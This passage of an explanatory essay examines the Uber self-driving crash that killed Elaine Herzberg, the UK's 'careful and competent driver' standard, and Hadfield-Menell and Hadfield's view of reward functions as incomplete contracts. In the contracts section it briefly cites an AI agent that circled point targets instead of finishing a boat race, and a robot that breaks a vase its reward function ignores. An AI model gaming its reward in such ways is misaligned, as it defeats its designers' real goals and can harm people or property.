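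At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a need to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and it expected the human operator to take over. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

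A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the delay mattered less than the limits on braking. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from her, travelling at 43 mph. Braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the force could build up only gradually. The car could have stopped in about 21 m with the full braking that the police thought possible on that road, about 0.92 g, ignoring the time brakes take to act. Gentle braking at about 1.8 metres per second squared from the first detection would also have been enough to stop in time.

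The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for about five of the last six seconds, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's oversight of testing. Uber's design depended on the domain assumption that somebody was watching the road, and Uber had done too little to ensure that somebody was.

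Under ISO 21448, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The discarded history and the missing goal are better described as insufficiencies of specification, since the software followed the rules its designers had chosen. The danger was known, as Uber's operators had reported people crossing away from marked crossings and their training covered it. But Uber may not have known that a person whose classification kept changing would appear to the software to have no direction of travel.

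Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the collision. Even if all those trips had been independent tests of the same system, completing them safely would have shown only that the chance of a death was below roughly one in 17,000 per trip. The trips showed less, because human operators could intervene.

A safety envelope might have helped, because the car could have avoided Herzberg without classifying her. Volvo's own emergency braking offered some protection of this kind, but Uber had switched it off, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

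Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to account for people crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This test on a known accident gives little information about how the software would respond to other unusual pedestrians.

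### The careful and competent driver

If nobody can specify every correct action of a self-driving car, regulators can compare the car with a good human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for people.

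The Act is not yet fully in force. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, proposed a draft statement with the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) reports that the department will analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text. Vehicles in a pilot scheme must already meet the same level of safety, and Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for full implementation.

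People often complain that the standard is vague. The department admits that its earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition, and participants in its public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. techUK, which represents technology companies, supports the standard but wants further guidance. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that one draft principle asks vehicles only to "be considerate around" vulnerable people, which sounds weaker than the standard.

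A vague standard can still settle clear cases, as the legal tests for defective products do. A careful driver who could see Herzberg would have slowed down, regardless of Uber's rules about marked crossings. The vagueness causes more trouble before an accident, when the government has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft therefore lists ten principles based on behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, adapting to the weather and responding to hazards "proactively". An examiner can test a vehicle against these, but Uber's engineers would not have learned from the principle about hazards that the software should keep an object's history when its classification changed.

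A more serious difficulty is that machines make mistakes no human driver would make. The department reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver in its assessment, such vehicles will collectively be as safe as those drivers. A short driving test supports this inference for people because examiners can take ordinary perception and memory for granted. The vehicle that struck Herzberg lost her direction of travel each time it reclassified her, which nobody who had watched her for four seconds would have done. Examiners have no reason to test human drivers for this, so a vehicle's good behaviour on familiar tasks is weaker evidence than a person's of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. The department accepts that automated vehicles "may introduce different risks".

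The two results that the Act is meant to achieve can also conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful human drivers would cause 50 deaths over some distance and automated vehicles would cause 20, of which 15 result from mistakes that no careful driver would make. The fleet is safer, but 15 people have died because a vehicle fell below the standard. It would be reasonable to let the fleet keep operating because it reduces deaths overall, and still count each of those 15 deaths as involving a failure so that the mistakes can be identified and corrected.

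Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The department declined to set one because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results and because collision data arrive only after authorisation. It cites research by Waymo, an American operator, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department treats this as evidence that the cars outperform an average driver, which is a lower standard than the Act's. The distance is also about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to assess deaths, so even a record with no deaths would not have been enough.

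### Stated objectives as incomplete contracts

Comparison with a good driver relies on shared expectations that nobody has written out in full. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposed that machines should use such expectations to fill gaps in their instructions. Designers often give a learning system its objective as a *reward function*, a formula that scores its actions, and routinely leave something out. For instance, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

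Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. Reward functions have similar gaps for similar reasons.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, but now a vase is in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function does not cover vases. A human worker whose contract did not cover vases either would walk round it, because law and custom add an implied term against breaking things. But if the boxes contained urgent medical equipment, the same community might want her to ignore the vase.

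Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict how a community would judge an action in its context. They do not want designers to write a list of norms into the machine, which would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract argument to language models, and *Reading the Room* (2026) examines their "normative competence".

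One objection is that the worker, unlike the robot, could lose her pay, her job or her reputation if she ignored implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such outside penalties seem hard to transfer to machines. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) likewise describes many difficulties in designing sanctions such as disabling AI agents or confiscating their assets. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that people feel guilt and shame even when nobody punishes them. Designers could imitate this by making a machine assign a penalty to any action that it predicts the community would condemn.

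The reply removes the need for punishment, but it depends on the machine's predictions. "Wrongful" is also at least as hard to specify as "pedestrian", so a machine would presumably have to learn the term from examples, with the same uncertainty about unusual cases. Nor can implied terms make up for poor perception. Uber's engineers did not need a norm against running people over, and a machine built to follow one would still have had to recognize that the object ahead was a person crossing the road.
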